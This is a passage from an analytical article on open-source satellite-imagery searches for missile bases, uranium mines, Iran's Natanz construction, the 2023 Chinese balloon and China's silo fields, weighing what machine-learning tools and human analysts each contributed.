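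But a small number of examples limits rules as well. Suppose analysts have 18 sites and set each condition to span the lowest and highest values among them. If new sites vary as much as the old ones, the chance that the next site falls outside the range on one measure is 2 ÷ (18 + 1), or about 11%, because any of the 19 sites is equally likely to have the lowest or the highest value. With three independent measures, the chance of falling outside at least one range is

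1 − (17/19)³ ≈ 28%.

With 94 known sites, it would be about 6%. Analysts can widen the ranges to allow for this, but then more ordinary valleys will pass too.

The calculation also assumes that undiscovered sites resemble the known ones, which may not be true. Analysts who look at the ends of mountain roads will tend to find bases there, and if they base a search rule on those finds, they will look in similar places again. Radio Free Asia's *North Korea disguises long-range missile base as golf course* (2025) describes a site on the outskirts of Pyongyang that the center's open-source team later identified from Planet and Airbus images. The team judged that the site could store and launch the North's latest intercontinental missiles. A search for new roads in steep valleys would probably have missed it.

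Choosing the measures also takes judgement. *Discrete Choices* (2019), a student poster from Tufts University, similarly used the locations of known North Korean missile facilities to map where unidentified ones were likely to be. Its measures included slope and roads, like the center's, but also rivers, mines, hospitals, factories, dams and existing military bases. Where two such maps disagree, researchers would need to know of more real sites to tell which set of measures is better.

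### Hundreds of candidates

OmniSci wrote that the search found "hundreds of potential new sites", which the center planned to explore further and then monitor. These were candidates, places where Planet's network had detected new roads and the software had matched the surrounding terrain to the analysts' conditions. Neither announcement mentions independent confirmation or suggests that a person had examined each place and identified a missile facility there.

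Neither the center nor the companies seem to have published a follow-up, a list of locations, or a count of how many candidates survived review. It is also unclear how many of the known sites the search recovered. Checking this would have been the easiest test to run, but it would have favored the search, because the analysts had used those same sites to set the conditions. A fairer test would leave out one known site, set the conditions from the rest, check whether the search found the missing site, and repeat this for each site.

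Most of the candidates were probably false positives. Beyond Parallel's *Undeclared North Korea* estimates that the North has about 20 undeclared missile operating bases, 15 of which the researchers had located. If that estimate is right and the search produced, say, 300 candidates, it could have found all five missing bases and still had a precision below 2%. The comparison is loose because OmniSci described the target as "nuclear missile production sites" and elsewhere as hidden nuclear sites, rather than operating bases. Factories and storage tunnels would add to the number of real targets, but mines, dams and radio masts also need new roads in the mountains.

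The list would still have been useful with low precision. North Korea covers about 120,000 square kilometres, so 300 candidates would be spread about nine times as thinly as the Missouri network's candidates. An analyst could check all 300 in 50 hours, at ten minutes each, provided sharp images of the places already existed.

Judging what a place is for takes much longer than ten minutes when the answer is not obvious. To study a base at Yeongjeo-dong, for example, Middlebury's analysts used moderate- and high-resolution images from Planet and more high-resolution images from DigitalGlobe, according to Arms Control Wonk, a blog founded by Jeffrey Lewis of the institute. That base was already known, since the United States had asked North Korea for access to it in 2000. Hundreds of unfamiliar valleys would have needed similar attention, with no earlier reporting to help.

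### No published missile-site network

The center does not appear to have published any account of training its own network to find air-defence or missile sites, and there seem to be no press reports of such a network, so there are no training data, error rates or results to assess. Marcum and colleagues at Missouri, not the center, conducted the Chinese air-defence study.

The center's analysts have mostly relied on inference. In Photonics Focus' *Satellite warriors*, Lewis explains that they never see a nuclear weapon and are lucky to see a vehicle carrying one, so they study infrastructure. A missile base under reconstruction may be about to receive a new type of missile, and a growing factory may be increasing production. The article also covers neural networks and automated monitoring, but its examples come from satellite companies and from Ollie Ballinger, a lecturer at University College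 London, who trained networks to spot ships transferring cargo at sea.

Lewis's account of the night before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 shows how the center usually works. Radar images showed armoured vehicles lined up on a road near Belgorod, close to the border, where earlier images had shown them parked in camps. The analysts then opened Google Maps, which showed congestion on the same road at about half past three in the morning. Google's software had measured the traffic, but working out why the road was blocked required people who already knew about the vehicles. The analysts posted their conclusion on Twitter a couple of hours before the invasion began.

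Human searchers have also made finds on a scale that people might expect from software. Decker Eveleth looked through images of China's western deserts and found 120 missile silos under construction, according to an Economist article that Glaser reproduces. Eveleth had come to the subject through Geo4Nonpro, the center's project in which volunteers help annotate satellite images.

### Uranium mines that look like copper mines

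The center did publish its ideas on how machine learning might help monitor a different target, uranium mining. Mining is the first step towards nuclear fuel or a bomb, so estimates of a country's uranium production can inform estimates of its arsenal. *Eyes on U* (Liu, Rodgers and colleagues, 2019) was the last of four papers on monitoring uranium mines and mills, the plants that extract uranium from ore. For the earlier papers, the center's researchers had used satellite images to pick out several possible undeclared sites. The machine-learning part of *Eyes on U* describes methods that analysts could use but includes no trained model or test results.

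Liu and colleagues distinguish software that works from individual pixels from software that treats neighbouring pixels as one object. They favour the object-based kind, citing studies that found it likely to be more accurate at detecting change. It might group all the pixels of a waste pond, for example, and calculate their average brightness at each wavelength. It would also calculate how much the brightness varies within the group, which they call texture. The software could then search the world for groups with similar values, and analysts would start with those places.

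This depends on measurements that distinguish uranium sites from others, which the center had already tried to get. Its researchers used images from Hyperion, a sensor on a NASA satellite that recorded light in 220 narrow wavelength bands, compared with three in an ordinary colour picture. Different minerals reflect these wavelengths differently, so averaging each band over a pit or waste pile gives a profile that analysts can compare with profiles from other places. The researchers hoped to derive a general profile for open-pit uranium mines.

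They could not do so because Hyperion's pixels were 30 metres wide and uranium makes up very little of the ore. If an ore contained 0.1% uranium, 99.9% of the material in a pixel would be something else. Liu and colleagues write that this "precludes the creation of a spectral signature for uranium". Yet in the machine-learning part they write that Hyperion had "shown promise" for filling a database of such signatures. The two statements are hard to reconcile, unless the database would rely on other materials typical of uranium mines, such as waste.

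Better imagery was not available at the time either. NASA had retired Hyperion's satellite in 2017, and a German-American sensor launched in 2018 also had 30-metre pixels. A usable database would have needed hundreds of images of uranium mines taken on different days. Several companies have since planned or launched satellites that record hundreds of spectral bands. When Lewis discussed these satellites with Photonics Focus, the center had still not identified a probable uranium mine in this way, though the data could allow it.

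In ordinary pictures, copper mines are the main source of confusion because copper and uranium producers use much of the same equipment. Liu and colleagues give several clues for telling them apart. A plant for ion exchange, a chemical process that separates uranium from other dissolved material, strongly suggests uranium because other metal producers rarely use it. They write that a plant for electrowinning, which recovers copper with an electric current, can rule out uranium mining "with relatively high certainty". But their picture of an electrowinning plant comes from Olympic Dam in Australia, which produces both copper and uranium, so a program that applied the rule strictly would reject a real uranium mine.

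Some mines would also be hard to detect in images. In one common method, operators pump a chemical solution underground to dissolve the uranium, then pipe it up for processing. This leaves small boreholes at the surface, though the processing plant may be visible elsewhere. Heat images can help show whether a mine is working, but Liu and colleagues found that a steep, sun-warmed hillside near a mine at Fuzhou in China also looked hot. A network given the heat data would need enough examples of warm hillsides to learn to ignore them.

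### The Saudi base that nobody was watching

The center missed construction near Dawadmi in Saudi Arabia for a different reason. Its analysts already knew about the base but seldom checked it. Sean O'Connor, whose list of air-defence sites the Missouri team later used, had identified the base for Jane's. Lewis (2013) discussed O'Connor's article at length in *Saudi Arabia’s Strategic Dyad* in July 2013. Lewis later found documents from the contractors who built the base's housing. They showed that it was a missile base, which independently supported O'Connor's reading of the images.

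In the summer of 2018, Fabian Hinz, an analyst on the team, examined the base and thought it now included a plant for making solid-fuel ballistic missiles. In the podcast episode *From Bone Saws to Ballistic Missiles*, Lewis and Stein (2019) say his colleagues doubted this because they thought that news of such a sale would have leaked and that nobody would build the plant at a missile base outsiders already knew about. Hinz did not push the point. The team returned to the images in the autumn, when it was less busy, and concluded that he was right. Lewis said in the episode that the plant looked Chinese but that this could not be proved.

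The center's analysts later looked again at the Landsat images and wrote in Trajectory Magazine that dramatic changes occurred within a few months of the base's identification. The two images they compared cannot date the start of work that precisely, but the second, from November 2014, shows that much of it happened within 16 months of Lewis's post. Landsat 8 alone would have passed over the base about 80 more times between that image and Hinz's discovery. An earlier sharp image could have shown the plant before it was finished. The analysts think that might have significantly affected the policy debate, since members of Congress took up the matter once the plant became public.

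The analysts also write that they could have automated the checks. Software would fetch each new image and alert them to any significant change in land use. Their workload would depend mostly on false alarms. If the center watched 500 sites and received one Landsat image of each every 16 days, the software would make about 11,400 comparisons a year. If 5% of those raised a false alarm, analysts would have about 11 to dismiss each week. They could manage that, though they might start to ignore the alerts if nearly all of them turned out to be roadworks or shadows. The software must also detect the right kind of change, unlike the program that picked up only shadows at Dawadmi.

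The lack of regular checks delayed the discovery by more than three years. The team's initial doubts about Hinz's reading of the buildings as a missile plant added only a few months. For a site that analysts already know about, even a crude alert could therefore be more useful than a better way of recognising missile plants, although it would not identify what the buildings were for. The hundreds of North Korean candidates would have needed the same regular checks if the center had monitored them as planned.

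## Findings made with company software: vehicles near Natanz and the 2023 balloon

The James Martin Center missed the construction near Dawadmi because its analysts seldom checked a base they already knew. Outside analysts had good reason to keep checking Natanz, Iran's main uranium-enrichment site. In July 2020 an explosion there destroyed a plant that assembled centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and Iran pledged to build a new one in "the heart of the mountains".

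Two Stanford University students, Arelena Shala and Katharine Leede, followed the construction for a class on verifying arms control treaties. *A class project shines new light on an Iranian nuclear facility*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), describes how the project began. Allison Puccioni, an imagery analyst affiliated with the center, suggested the site and offered to put the students in touch with BlackSky, a satellite company. Orbital Insight, a data-analysis company, supplied software that detected vehicles. Janes published the results in its intelligence magazine in mid-2021.

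### Counting vehicles at a known site

Orbital Insight's software had an easier task than the Missouri network, which had to reject nearly all of the land it processed. The software only had to count vehicles in two places that people had already chosen, a car park outside the main Natanz site and a support area for the new construction to the south. Vehicle detectors are also easier to train, because vehicles are common and look much the same in most countries. A company can train a detector once and sell it to many customers.

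The software counted vehicles in 84 images taken between May 2018 and May 2021. The team concluded that work on the new site began between 30 August and 14 September 2020, and that the number of vehicles there rose ninefold over the next three months. The two-week window is probably the gap between an image with no visible work and the next usable one. The team also tracked new roads and growing mounds of excavated earth, so it is unclear whether the date came from these changes or from the vehicle counts.

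A vehicle count can help show when work started and how fast it went, but not what was being built, since a centrifuge hall, a storage tunnel and a road depot might all need the same lorries. People worked out the purpose from other evidence. Koettl (2020), in *Iran Is Moving Key Facility at Nuclear Site Underground, Satellite Images Show*, pointed to two tunnel entrances on either side of a ridge that looked large enough to hold a building the size of the destroyed plant. Iran had also pledged to replace the plant, though it did not name this ridge as the site.

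The project was not discovered with the software either. In *Update on Natanz*, Albright, Burkhard and Pabian (2021) refer to a report on the construction that their institute published on 30 October 2020, and describe rapid progress at the largest mountain in the area. By mid-2021 Shala and Leede were highly confident that the site was for centrifuge assembly. Janes' *Nuclear site under construction in Iran* (2021) called this only "likely".

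BlackSky also supplied bursts of up to 20 images taken within minutes, which the team joined into short animations. In one, vehicles moved back and forth in front of a tunnel. The students inferred that these were construction vehicles levelling the road so that something heavy could go inside. The movement is better evidence that the vehicles were levelling the road than that something heavy was going into the tunnel.

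### A nine-fold rise from how many?

In their accounts of the study, CISAC, Janes and the news site Defense One do not report an error rate for the vehicle detector, any count by hand or the starting number of vehicles. The starting number matters because a single mistake would affect a rise from 2 vehicles to 18 much more than a rise from 20 to 180.

If the software missed a third of the vehicles in every image, the ratio would still be about nine, because both counts would shrink by the same proportion. Mistaking other objects for vehicles, however, could make the rise look smaller or larger than it was. If the true count rose from 2 to 18 and the software also counted two site cabins as vehicles in each image, it would report a rise from 4 to 20, which is only five-fold. If the true count rose from 2 to 10 while builders brought in eight cabins or skips that the software counted as vehicles,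 it would report a nine-fold rise instead of a five-fold one.

One person could have checked the software's vehicle counts by hand in 14 hours, at ten minutes for each of the 84 images. The software therefore cannot have saved much labour in this study, although it could in a programme monitoring hundreds of sites. A moderate error rate would probably not overturn the finding that activity grew, because the roads and mounds of earth grew too.

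The timing of the images is a more serious problem. Eighty-four images over three years is an average of one every 13 days, and they may not have been evenly spaced. Suppose a site has 40 vehicles during a shift and 8 outside it. If the early images were taken outside working hours and the later ones during them, the count rises five-fold even though activity at the site has not. Friday, the weekly day of rest in Iran, could have a similar effect. GPS World's *Geospatial imagery shows activity at Iranian nuclear facility* explains that BlackSky could photograph the site several times a day, rather than once at roughly the same hour. That helps show how activity changes during a working day, but to measure a long-term trend, an analyst should compare images from similar hours and weekdays, or at least publish the time of each image beside its count.

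Defense One's *How AI Is Revealing the Secrets of Iran’s Nascent Centrifuge Factory* reports that the number of vehicles fell in the spring of 2021. Puccioni judged from this drop, the hardened roads and a new car park that the facility was mostly complete and might begin assembling centrifuges in 18 months to two years. But Iran's new year holiday lasts about two weeks from late March, and Ramadan began in mid-April that year. Both could have reduced the number of vehicles even if the main building work wasn't finished.

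Both suppliers could also use the study to advertise their products, and Puccioni was a consultant to BlackSky. These interests are not a reason to reject the dates, but they make the lack of a published error rate more concerning.

### Searching from a drawing

On 4 February 2023, a US fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina after the balloon had crossed North America. About a week later, Corey Jaskolski, the founder of Synthetaic, a small AI company in Wisconsin, decided to look for the balloon in Planet's satellite images. He had no satellite picture of it to start from, and companies usually use thousands of labelled examples to train a detector.

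Synthetaic's software, RAIC (Rapid Automatic Image Categorization), instead searched by example. In Defense One's *A ‘ChatGPT’ For Satellite Photos Already Exists*, Jaskolski describes its design only in outline, but tools of this kind generally work in the same way. A network already trained on a large number of images converts each image chip into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Chips that look alike get similar lists. The software stores these lists, converts the user's query image into another list, and measures how closely each stored list matches it. A common measure is cosine similarity,

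similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|),

where a and b are the two lists, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |a| and |b| are their lengths as vectors. Real lists have hundreds of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If the query is (3, 4), a chip with the list (4, 3) scores 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96, and a chip with (4, −3) scores 0. The software ranks the chips by score and shows the user the best matches. The user marks the correct ones, and the software can then search again using real examples.

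The network needs no labels for the particular object, although its original training used a great many images. The method is weaker when nobody knows whether the images contain the object, because it ranks some result first even if the object is absent. A person has to decide whether that result is the object or only the closest match.

Jaskolski drew a red, a green and a blue circle as his query, overlapping like a snowman. Many satellites photograph each colour a fraction of a second apart, so a moving object appears as a separate image in each colour. Jaskolski later told Ashley Smart, a reporter for BizTimes in Milwaukee, that the drawing was "really quite wrong". The balloon flew so high that its three images lay far apart instead of overlapping. RAIC still returned a match over South Carolina within two minutes.

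Planet's *One more way AI can help us harness one of the most underutilized datasets*, which includes Jaskolski's own account, describes the rest of the search. The team used the first real image as the new query and worked backwards across the United States, using wind models and social media sightings to choose images. After losing the balloon over Alaska, they loaded seven days of images covering eastern China, Taiwan, the Koreas, much of Japan and the surrounding seas. Loading these images, about 60 terabytes, took much longer than searching them. The team found a match in the Philippine Sea from 20 January and, starting from there, found the balloon four more times in the western Pacific. The earliest image, from 15 January, showed it 25 kilometres off the Chinese island of Hainan.

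In total, Synthetaic reported 12 detections of this balloon and one of a similar balloon over Colombia. It did not report how many wrong matches people rejected or how many images of the balloon the software missed, so the software's precision and recall are unknown. The search over East Asia was a broad area search, but most of the others covered places where people already expected to find the balloon.

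### Who checked the balloon's track

Jaskolski's team first checked the South Carolina object's size and shape against what they expected, and its position against wind maps and nearby sightings. They also calculated its altitude. The New York Times then investigated the track before publishing it. Jaskolski told Smart that three Times reporters ran their own wind models and calculations. This check was serious but not fully independent, because the reporters were also helping with the search and sometimes supplied information.

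A later test came from Keto and Watters (2024), who worked for the Galileo Project at Harvard, which looks for objects of extraterrestrial origin. In *Detection of Moving Objects in Earth Observation Satellite Images*, they wanted to measure the speed and altitude of objects in Planet's images, and the balloons made good test targets. Planet told them which images to use.

Their altitude calculation relies on parallax. As the satellite moves between exposures, a high object seems to shift against the ground. If the satellite is at height H and moves a distance S while the balloon's image shifts by G on the ground, the balloon's height is

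h = H × G ÷ (S + G).

For example, if a satellite 500 kilometres up moves 3,000 metres while an object's image shifts 133 metres, the object is about 21.2 kilometres high. Keto and Watters measured the balloon's height over Missouri as 21,206 metres, with an estimated error of 341 metres. Planet's earlier figure, from an image over South Dakota, was 20,117 metres. The difference is slightly more than three times Keto and Watters's error, although they describe it as within that range. But Planet had given no error for its figure, and the balloon may have climbed between the two places.

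The result is strong evidence that the Missouri object was a high-altitude balloon, but it does not test the rest of the route. An image from British Columbia gave physically impossible positions. Snow had left no visible features on the ground, so Planet's software seems to have lined up the colours on the balloon instead. This casts some doubt on Jaskolski's own altitude measurement of 58,000 feet (about 17,700 metres), which he gives in Geospatial World's *AI Startup Uses Satellite Imagery to Retrace Path of Chinese Balloon* after mentioning a match over Canadian snow. The measurement is unreliable if it came from the British Columbia image, and even if it came from another, it is well below both other figures.

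In ABC11's *Timeline*, a senior US military official places the balloon north of the Aleutian Islands on 28 January, over Canada's Northwest Territories on 30 January and over northern Idaho on 31 January. Synthetaic had it entering the United States north of Spokane, Washington, near the Idaho border, so the two accounts agree fairly well there. The official's account begins in Alaska, so it can't be used to check Synthetaic's earlier positions over the Pacific. The evidence for those positions was the balloon's appearance in the images and the wind models.

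The balloon's path between detections is also less certain than the detections. Jaskolski wrote that the balloon had passed south of Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana and had not flown over any military base. But the images that Planet listed for Keto and Watters have a 46-hour gap between British Columbia on 31 January and South Dakota on 2 February, and the balloon crossed Montana during that time. Unless another of the 12 detections falls in the gap, the route past the base depends on wind models and ground sightings. A company representative told Taiwan News that daily pictures could not provide fine detail about the journey.

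The launch site is also an inference. Jaskolski wrote that RAIC had traced the balloon to its "original launch location", but the earliest detection was over the sea. Planet labelled a place on Hainan's east coast, 116 kilometres from that detection, a "possible" launch site. A RAIC search from a single example also produced candidate launch sites in mainland China and Mongolia.

### Search by example since the balloon

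Several newer tools let anyone search this way. *EarthEmbeddingExplorer* (2026) is an open website with embeddings for 248,719 patches of imagery from Sentinel-2, a pair of European satellites whose free images have 10-metre pixels. Users can search with text, an image or a location. *Zero-Shot Satellite Image Retrieval through Joint Embeddings* (2026) describes a worldwide search that starts from a written request. The software compares the request with descriptions that another model generated for about 100,000 images, then uses the images with the best-matching descriptions to search the rest of the world.

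In *Lens*, Akbari Asanjan, Upadhyaya and colleagues (2026) give some of the clearest measurements of how well search by example works. Their system uses DINOv3, a general-purpose image network from Meta, without retraining it. Each embedding represents a square 160 metres wide. The user clicks on one point, and the system returns every square that looks similar enough.

They tested the system on 5,128 Sentinel-2 images, simulating 30 clicks for each of eight kinds of land cover. F1 ranged from 0.09 for wetlands to 0.80 for water and averaged 0.39. Those figures use the best similarity threshold for each kind of land cover, which an analyst without the correct labels could not have known. With a fixed threshold of 0.30, the average was 0.27. Wetlands made up only 1.2% of the area, and 6.6% of the system's results for them were correct. That is more than five times the rate expected from picking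 at random, but about 14 results were wrong for every correct one.

Two corrections improved the results. DINOv3's embeddings partly depend on a square's position in its image, so the corner of one image tends to match the same corner of another. Removing this positional component raised average F1 from 0.28 to 0.35. Subtracting the average embedding of the whole area then raised it to 0.39. The subtraction usually helped when the target covered less than about 13% of the area and often hurt when it covered more, so it should suit searches for rare targets.

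In a search for irrigated fields in Saudi Arabia, raising the threshold from 0.30 to 0.60 cut recall from 0.55 to 0.27 without improving precision, which stayed at about 0.45. The land-cover map used for scoring was patchy, so the true figures were probably higher. Akbari Asanjan and colleagues did not test the system on individual objects. A compact Chinese air-defence site would cover only two or three squares, and a launch pad would be a pixel or two across, so these results are little evidence of whether the system could find one. The researchers suggest using a search to collect a first hundred labelled examples and then training an ordinary detector. The Missouri team used a similar number, 94 sites.

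### Detectors that take written requests

Other software lets a user type the name of an object and marks each place where it detects one. *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (Tsourveloudis, 2026) tested five such detectors, trained mainly on ground-level photographs, on 3,592 overhead images containing 86,558 labelled objects of 80 kinds. The best detector found a quarter of the objects, and 69% of its detections were false, giving an F1 score of 27.6%.

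Some of the software found fewer objects when given long lists of names. A detector called Grounding DINO found 218 objects when given all 80 names at once, and up to 3,409 when given only the names of things that were in each image. An analyst looking for hidden sites would not know in advance what each image contained. Adding the words "aerial view of" raised precision to 93%, but the detector then missed almost 98% of the objects.

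Training on overhead images helps a great deal, but it requires some of the labelling that these tools were meant to avoid. The detector in Google's *Earth AI* (2025) accepts written requests, but its developers still tuned it on 67,000 images with more than 3.5 million labelled objects. *On-the-Fly OVD Adaptation with FLAME* (2025) started from a detector adapted to overhead images and improved it with a few examples labelled by the user. Its average precision, which combines precision at different levels of recall, was about 54% on each of two public collections. The method could not start when the first written search found nothing, which may well happen with an unfamiliar kind of facility. In *RS-OVC* (2026), giving the software three example images improved its counting results by 25 to 50% over text alone on most test collections.

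### Asking a vision-language model

A vision-language model answers questions about an image in words, so an analyst could ask it what a site is. *RRS-10K* (Lai, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 43 such models on questions about 10,738 satellite images of military facilities, including airfields, ports, radar stations and launch sites.

| Task | Best score | Model | Average of all models |
|---|---|---|---|
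| Name the type of military site | 87.9% | Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 54.0% |
| Choose what a facility is used for | 66.7% | Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 28.7% |
| Count objects | 63.5% | Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking (Alibaba) | 40.9% |
| Draw a box around a described object | 49.9% | GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) | 4.7% |

The average score for judging use is close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The box-drawing scores are harder to interpret, because Gemini 3 Flash, which had the best overall average, and several strong Qwen models all scored exactly zero. They may have given coordinates in a format that the scoring program could not read. GPT-5.4 may also have had an advantage, because Lai and colleagues used it to write the object descriptions. Companies have since released stronger models, which could do considerably better. Small objects seem to be a more general difficulty, though.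 In *RICapBench* (2026), every model located objects less accurately in scenes crowded with small ones.

Lai and colleagues also included questions meant to trick models into reporting facilities that were not there, and the best model answered 99.4% of them correctly. In a broad area search, where nearly every chip is empty, even a 0.6% error rate could produce far more false alarms than real sites. Such a model might be more useful for reviewing the 2,079 candidates from the Missouri search than for scanning the coast, but they did not test this.

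Models have trouble with small objects partly because online services shrink, squeeze or reject large images before the model processes them, as *Know When to Zoom* (2026) found. A vehicle that was clear in the original may reach the model as a smudge. Cutting a photograph into up to nine pieces raised the accuracy of Claude and Gemini models on questions about small objects by 11.1 to 14.5 percentage points. The test did not measure missile-site searches, but cutting up the images first is still worthwhile for anyone using these services to count lorries at a place like Natanz.

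## China's missile silo fields, found by eye in 2021

In the summer of 2021, researchers made the best-known discovery of these years without a deep-learning detector. They found three fields in China's northern deserts where builders were digging silos, the underground tubes from which a country can launch intercontinental ballistic missiles. The fields have room for 320 silos. A year earlier, the US Department of Defense had estimated that China had about 100 such missiles in total. The people who found the first two fields described searching satellite images by eye.

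### From a television clip to a visual signature

In January 2019 Hans Kristensen was trying to work out where a clip from CCTV-7, a Chinese state television channel, had been filmed. It showed missile launchers driving along highways and through mountain streams. A state newspaper had said only that the exercise took place in the "plateau and desert areas" of the north-west. Kristensen matched scenes from the clip with satellite images and traced the launchers to a road outside Jilantai, a city in Inner Mongolia, as he describes in the Federation of American Scientists' *Chinese DF-26 Missile Launchers Deploy To New Missile Training Area* (2019). In the surrounding desert he mapped a training area of more than 1,000 square kilometres with over 100 launch pads.

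He kept watching it, and that September he reported what looked like a new type of silo. *New Missile Silo And DF-41 Launchers Seen In Chinese Nuclear Missile Training* (2019) based the identification on comparisons with other silos. The opening was 5 to 6 metres across, compared with 8 to 9 metres for older Chinese silos, and it lacked the large vents that protect liquid-fuelled missiles from the heat of launch. A vehicle could back up onto a 30-metre pad beside it and lower in a missile in one piece, as at Russian silos. The Pentagon had also written that China seemed to be considering silos for the DF-41, its newest solid-fuel missile.

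By February 2021 Kristensen had counted 16 silos at Jilantai. Solid buildings had covered the earlier silos during construction, but the 11 newest had a different cover, which *China's Expanding Missile Training Area* describes as a climate tent or possibly an inflated bubble. Sharp images from the satellite company Maxar cost too much for searching large areas, so he first spotted new structures in free European images with 10-metre pixels and then examined them in Maxar's images.

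The bubbles were air-filled domes like those that cover tennis courts in winter. They kept freezing weather and sandstorms off the concrete and hid the work from satellites, but their size made the silos much easier to find. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China’s Missile Silo Construction*, a typical dome covers 4,125 square metres. That is about 460 pixels in one of Planet's 3-metre images, while an open silo 6 metres across would cover about three.

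### Searching the desert block by block

Jeffrey Lewis of the James Martin Center and friends of his in Washington had heard rumours that China was building silos faster than outside researchers realised. Admiral Charles Richard, who commanded US nuclear forces, had also publicly told Congress in April of a "breathtaking expansion", according to the Washington Post's first report on the silos, *China Is Building More Than 100 New Missile Silos In Its Western Desert* (2021). Lewis suggested that Decker Eveleth, an undergraduate and former intern at the center, take a look.

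In *Nuclear Silos in the Chinese Desert* (Arms Control Wonk, 2021), Lewis describes how Eveleth searched China for domes like those at Jilantai. At one point, Eveleth divided Inner Mongolia into a grid and searched it block by block. At the pace of the Missouri students who searched the Chinese coast by eye, that region alone would take about 750 hours, though domes are large enough to show up in coarser images, which a person can scan faster. Eveleth found his match further west, near Yumen in Gansu province. Lewis then had Planet take sharp images of the most important parts of the site.

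Lewis credits Eveleth's talent and diligence, and the Planet account that the center gave him. Neither Lewis nor Cipriani, who wrote about the search for Middlebury, mentions a trained detector. Cipriani describes Eveleth "scouring" commercial images and quotes Lewis praising a "clever search strategy".

Lewis and Eveleth (2021) argue in *Chinese ICBM Silos* that the silo fields could not have been found without frequent, wide-area images like Planet's, because a single sharp image covers only about 30 square miles. They are right about sharp images, but Planet was not the only possible source of wide-area images. A dome would cover about 40 pixels in the free European images that Kristensen used at Jilantai, which is enough to notice a new structure, though perhaps not to recognise it.

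Korda found the second field in July, near Hami in Xinjiang, by searching outwards from Yumen. He projected a total of 110 silos from the size of the fenced area, as domes stood over only 14 sites and earth had been cleared at 19 more. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, which is part of the US Air Force, found the third field, near Ordos in Inner Mongolia, and publicised it on 12 August, according to the Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered*.

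| Field | First report, 2021 | Silos in the first reports | Silos in the 2026 estimate | Main type of cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yumen | 30 June | 119 | 120 | Rectangular domes |
| Hami | 26 July | 110 (projected) | 110 | Rectangular domes, most of them longer |
| Ordos | 12 August | About 40 | 90 | Round domes |

The recall of Eveleth's search can't be calculated, because Lewis and Eveleth don't list the areas he covered or the dates of the images. Recall can't be calculated for most of the machine searches either. The Ordos field lies in the region Eveleth had divided into blocks, but construction there began in April or May 2021, and he may have searched that block before any domes went up.

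The two men first said that all the construction at Yumen had happened since February 2021, then corrected this to March 2020, explaining that they had "simply overlooked some earlier construction". They may have missed it because eleven of the first structures there were solid sheds rather than the domes they were looking for.

### What software could have taken over

Most of the steps that led to Eveleth's search depended on information that was not in the satellite images. Kristensen needed the television clip to find Jilantai, and he needed to know about vents, fuel and Russian designs to interpret a hole in the ground as a new type of silo. Lewis's rumours gave Eveleth a reason to spend weeks searching empty desert. A white dome looks much the same over a silo as over a tennis court, so Eveleth could interpret the domes only because images of Jilantai showed circular pits before domes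 covered them.

A detector could probably have done much of the work of scanning the desert for more domes. Jilantai had only about ten examples to train on, far fewer than the roughly 100 Chinese sites the Missouri team used to train each of its search networks, but domes are simpler than those sites and stand out against bare ground. Search by example, the method that found the Chinese balloon, can start from a single picture. However, a detector trained on so few domes might have learned their shape too closely and missed the round ones at Ordos.

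Once Yumen was public, searchers also had its layout, an almost perfect triangular grid with about 3 kilometres between neighbouring silos. Software can use such a pattern to remove nearly all false positives. Suppose a dome detector raised false alarms as often as the Missouri network did in 2017, about one for every 43 square kilometres. Inner Mongolia covers roughly 1.18 million square kilometres, so it would produce about 27,000. Now suppose the software keeps a candidate only if at least four others lie between 2.7 and 3.3 kilometres from it. The ring between those distances has an area of

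π × (3.3² − 2.7²) ≈ 11.3 square kilometres,

and would contain 0.26 other false alarms on average. If false alarms were scattered at random, about one in 6,000 would have four or more such neighbours, which leaves four or five in the whole region. A silo in the middle of a triangular grid has six. The rule would drop some silos at the edges, but an analyst who opened the image would see them at once.

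People also build greenhouses, oil wells and wind turbines in regular patterns, so real false alarms are not random. The rule would also work less well at Ordos, where the silos are about as far apart but less regularly placed. Still, the rule would have made Korda's search outward from Yumen almost trivial. Cannaday and colleagues had already used a related idea on air-defence sites, keeping a candidate only if it had the right objects nearby.

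Software would not have helped Eveleth as much. The silos at Jilantai were 2.2 to 4.4 kilometres apart, so nobody had reason to look for a strict grid before the Yumen field was found. The task software could do best became possible only after a person had found that first field.

Nobody seems to have since published a neural network trained on these silos. The closest study is Tearline's *A Geospatial Strategy to Locate Future Chinese ICBM Silo Fields*, which measures bedrock depth, slope, land cover and distance to a railway at the three fields and proposes searching for similar places. This resembles the James Martin Center's search for North Korean bases, but with only three examples. By the same calculation used for those bases, the next field would have about a 94% chance of falling outside the known range on at least one of the four measures. Searchers would have to set very loose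 limits, and much of northern China might then fall within them.

### Silos or wind turbines?

Some people suggested that the evenly spaced building sites at Yumen were the start of a wind farm, as Kristensen and Korda (2021) acknowledge. This was plausible because the desert there is windy and Yumen was best known for a large wind farm. The Chinese government neither confirmed nor denied that the sites were silos. RUSI's *De-constructing Talk on Missile Silo Construction in China* describes Beijing as silent while Chinese media "have come out in defence".

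Before they published, Lewis and Eveleth had worried that the site might be a wind farm. They had Planet photograph spots where no dome yet stood, and the images showed circular excavations. Near the middle of the field was what looked like a military base, with roads that seemed designed to make access difficult. They also saw a partly buried bunker with ten trenches, each leading to a different dome. Lewis thought the trenches were for cables from a launch control centre. Wind turbines also need cables, but they don't need a bunker. Eveleth adds in *Obstacle or Opportunity For U.S.-Chinese Nuclear Arms Control?*, published in The National Interest, that no civilian project would need so much infrastructure at each site.

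Removing the covers allowed a better test of the wind-farm explanation, because towers should have followed if the domes had hidden turbine foundations. By late 2021, builders had removed more than 40 covers across the sites, at least 29 of them at Yumen. The Federation of American Scientists saw what appeared to be silo hatches on raised mounds, with wide-turning roads for long vehicles. Its researchers also examined a site with a similar pattern but much shorter spacing, and sharper images showed that the structures there were much smaller and belonged to wind turbines. There are signs that China may also put turbines between the silos at Yumen, but that would not support the wind-farm explanation, since some American silos also have turbines nearby.

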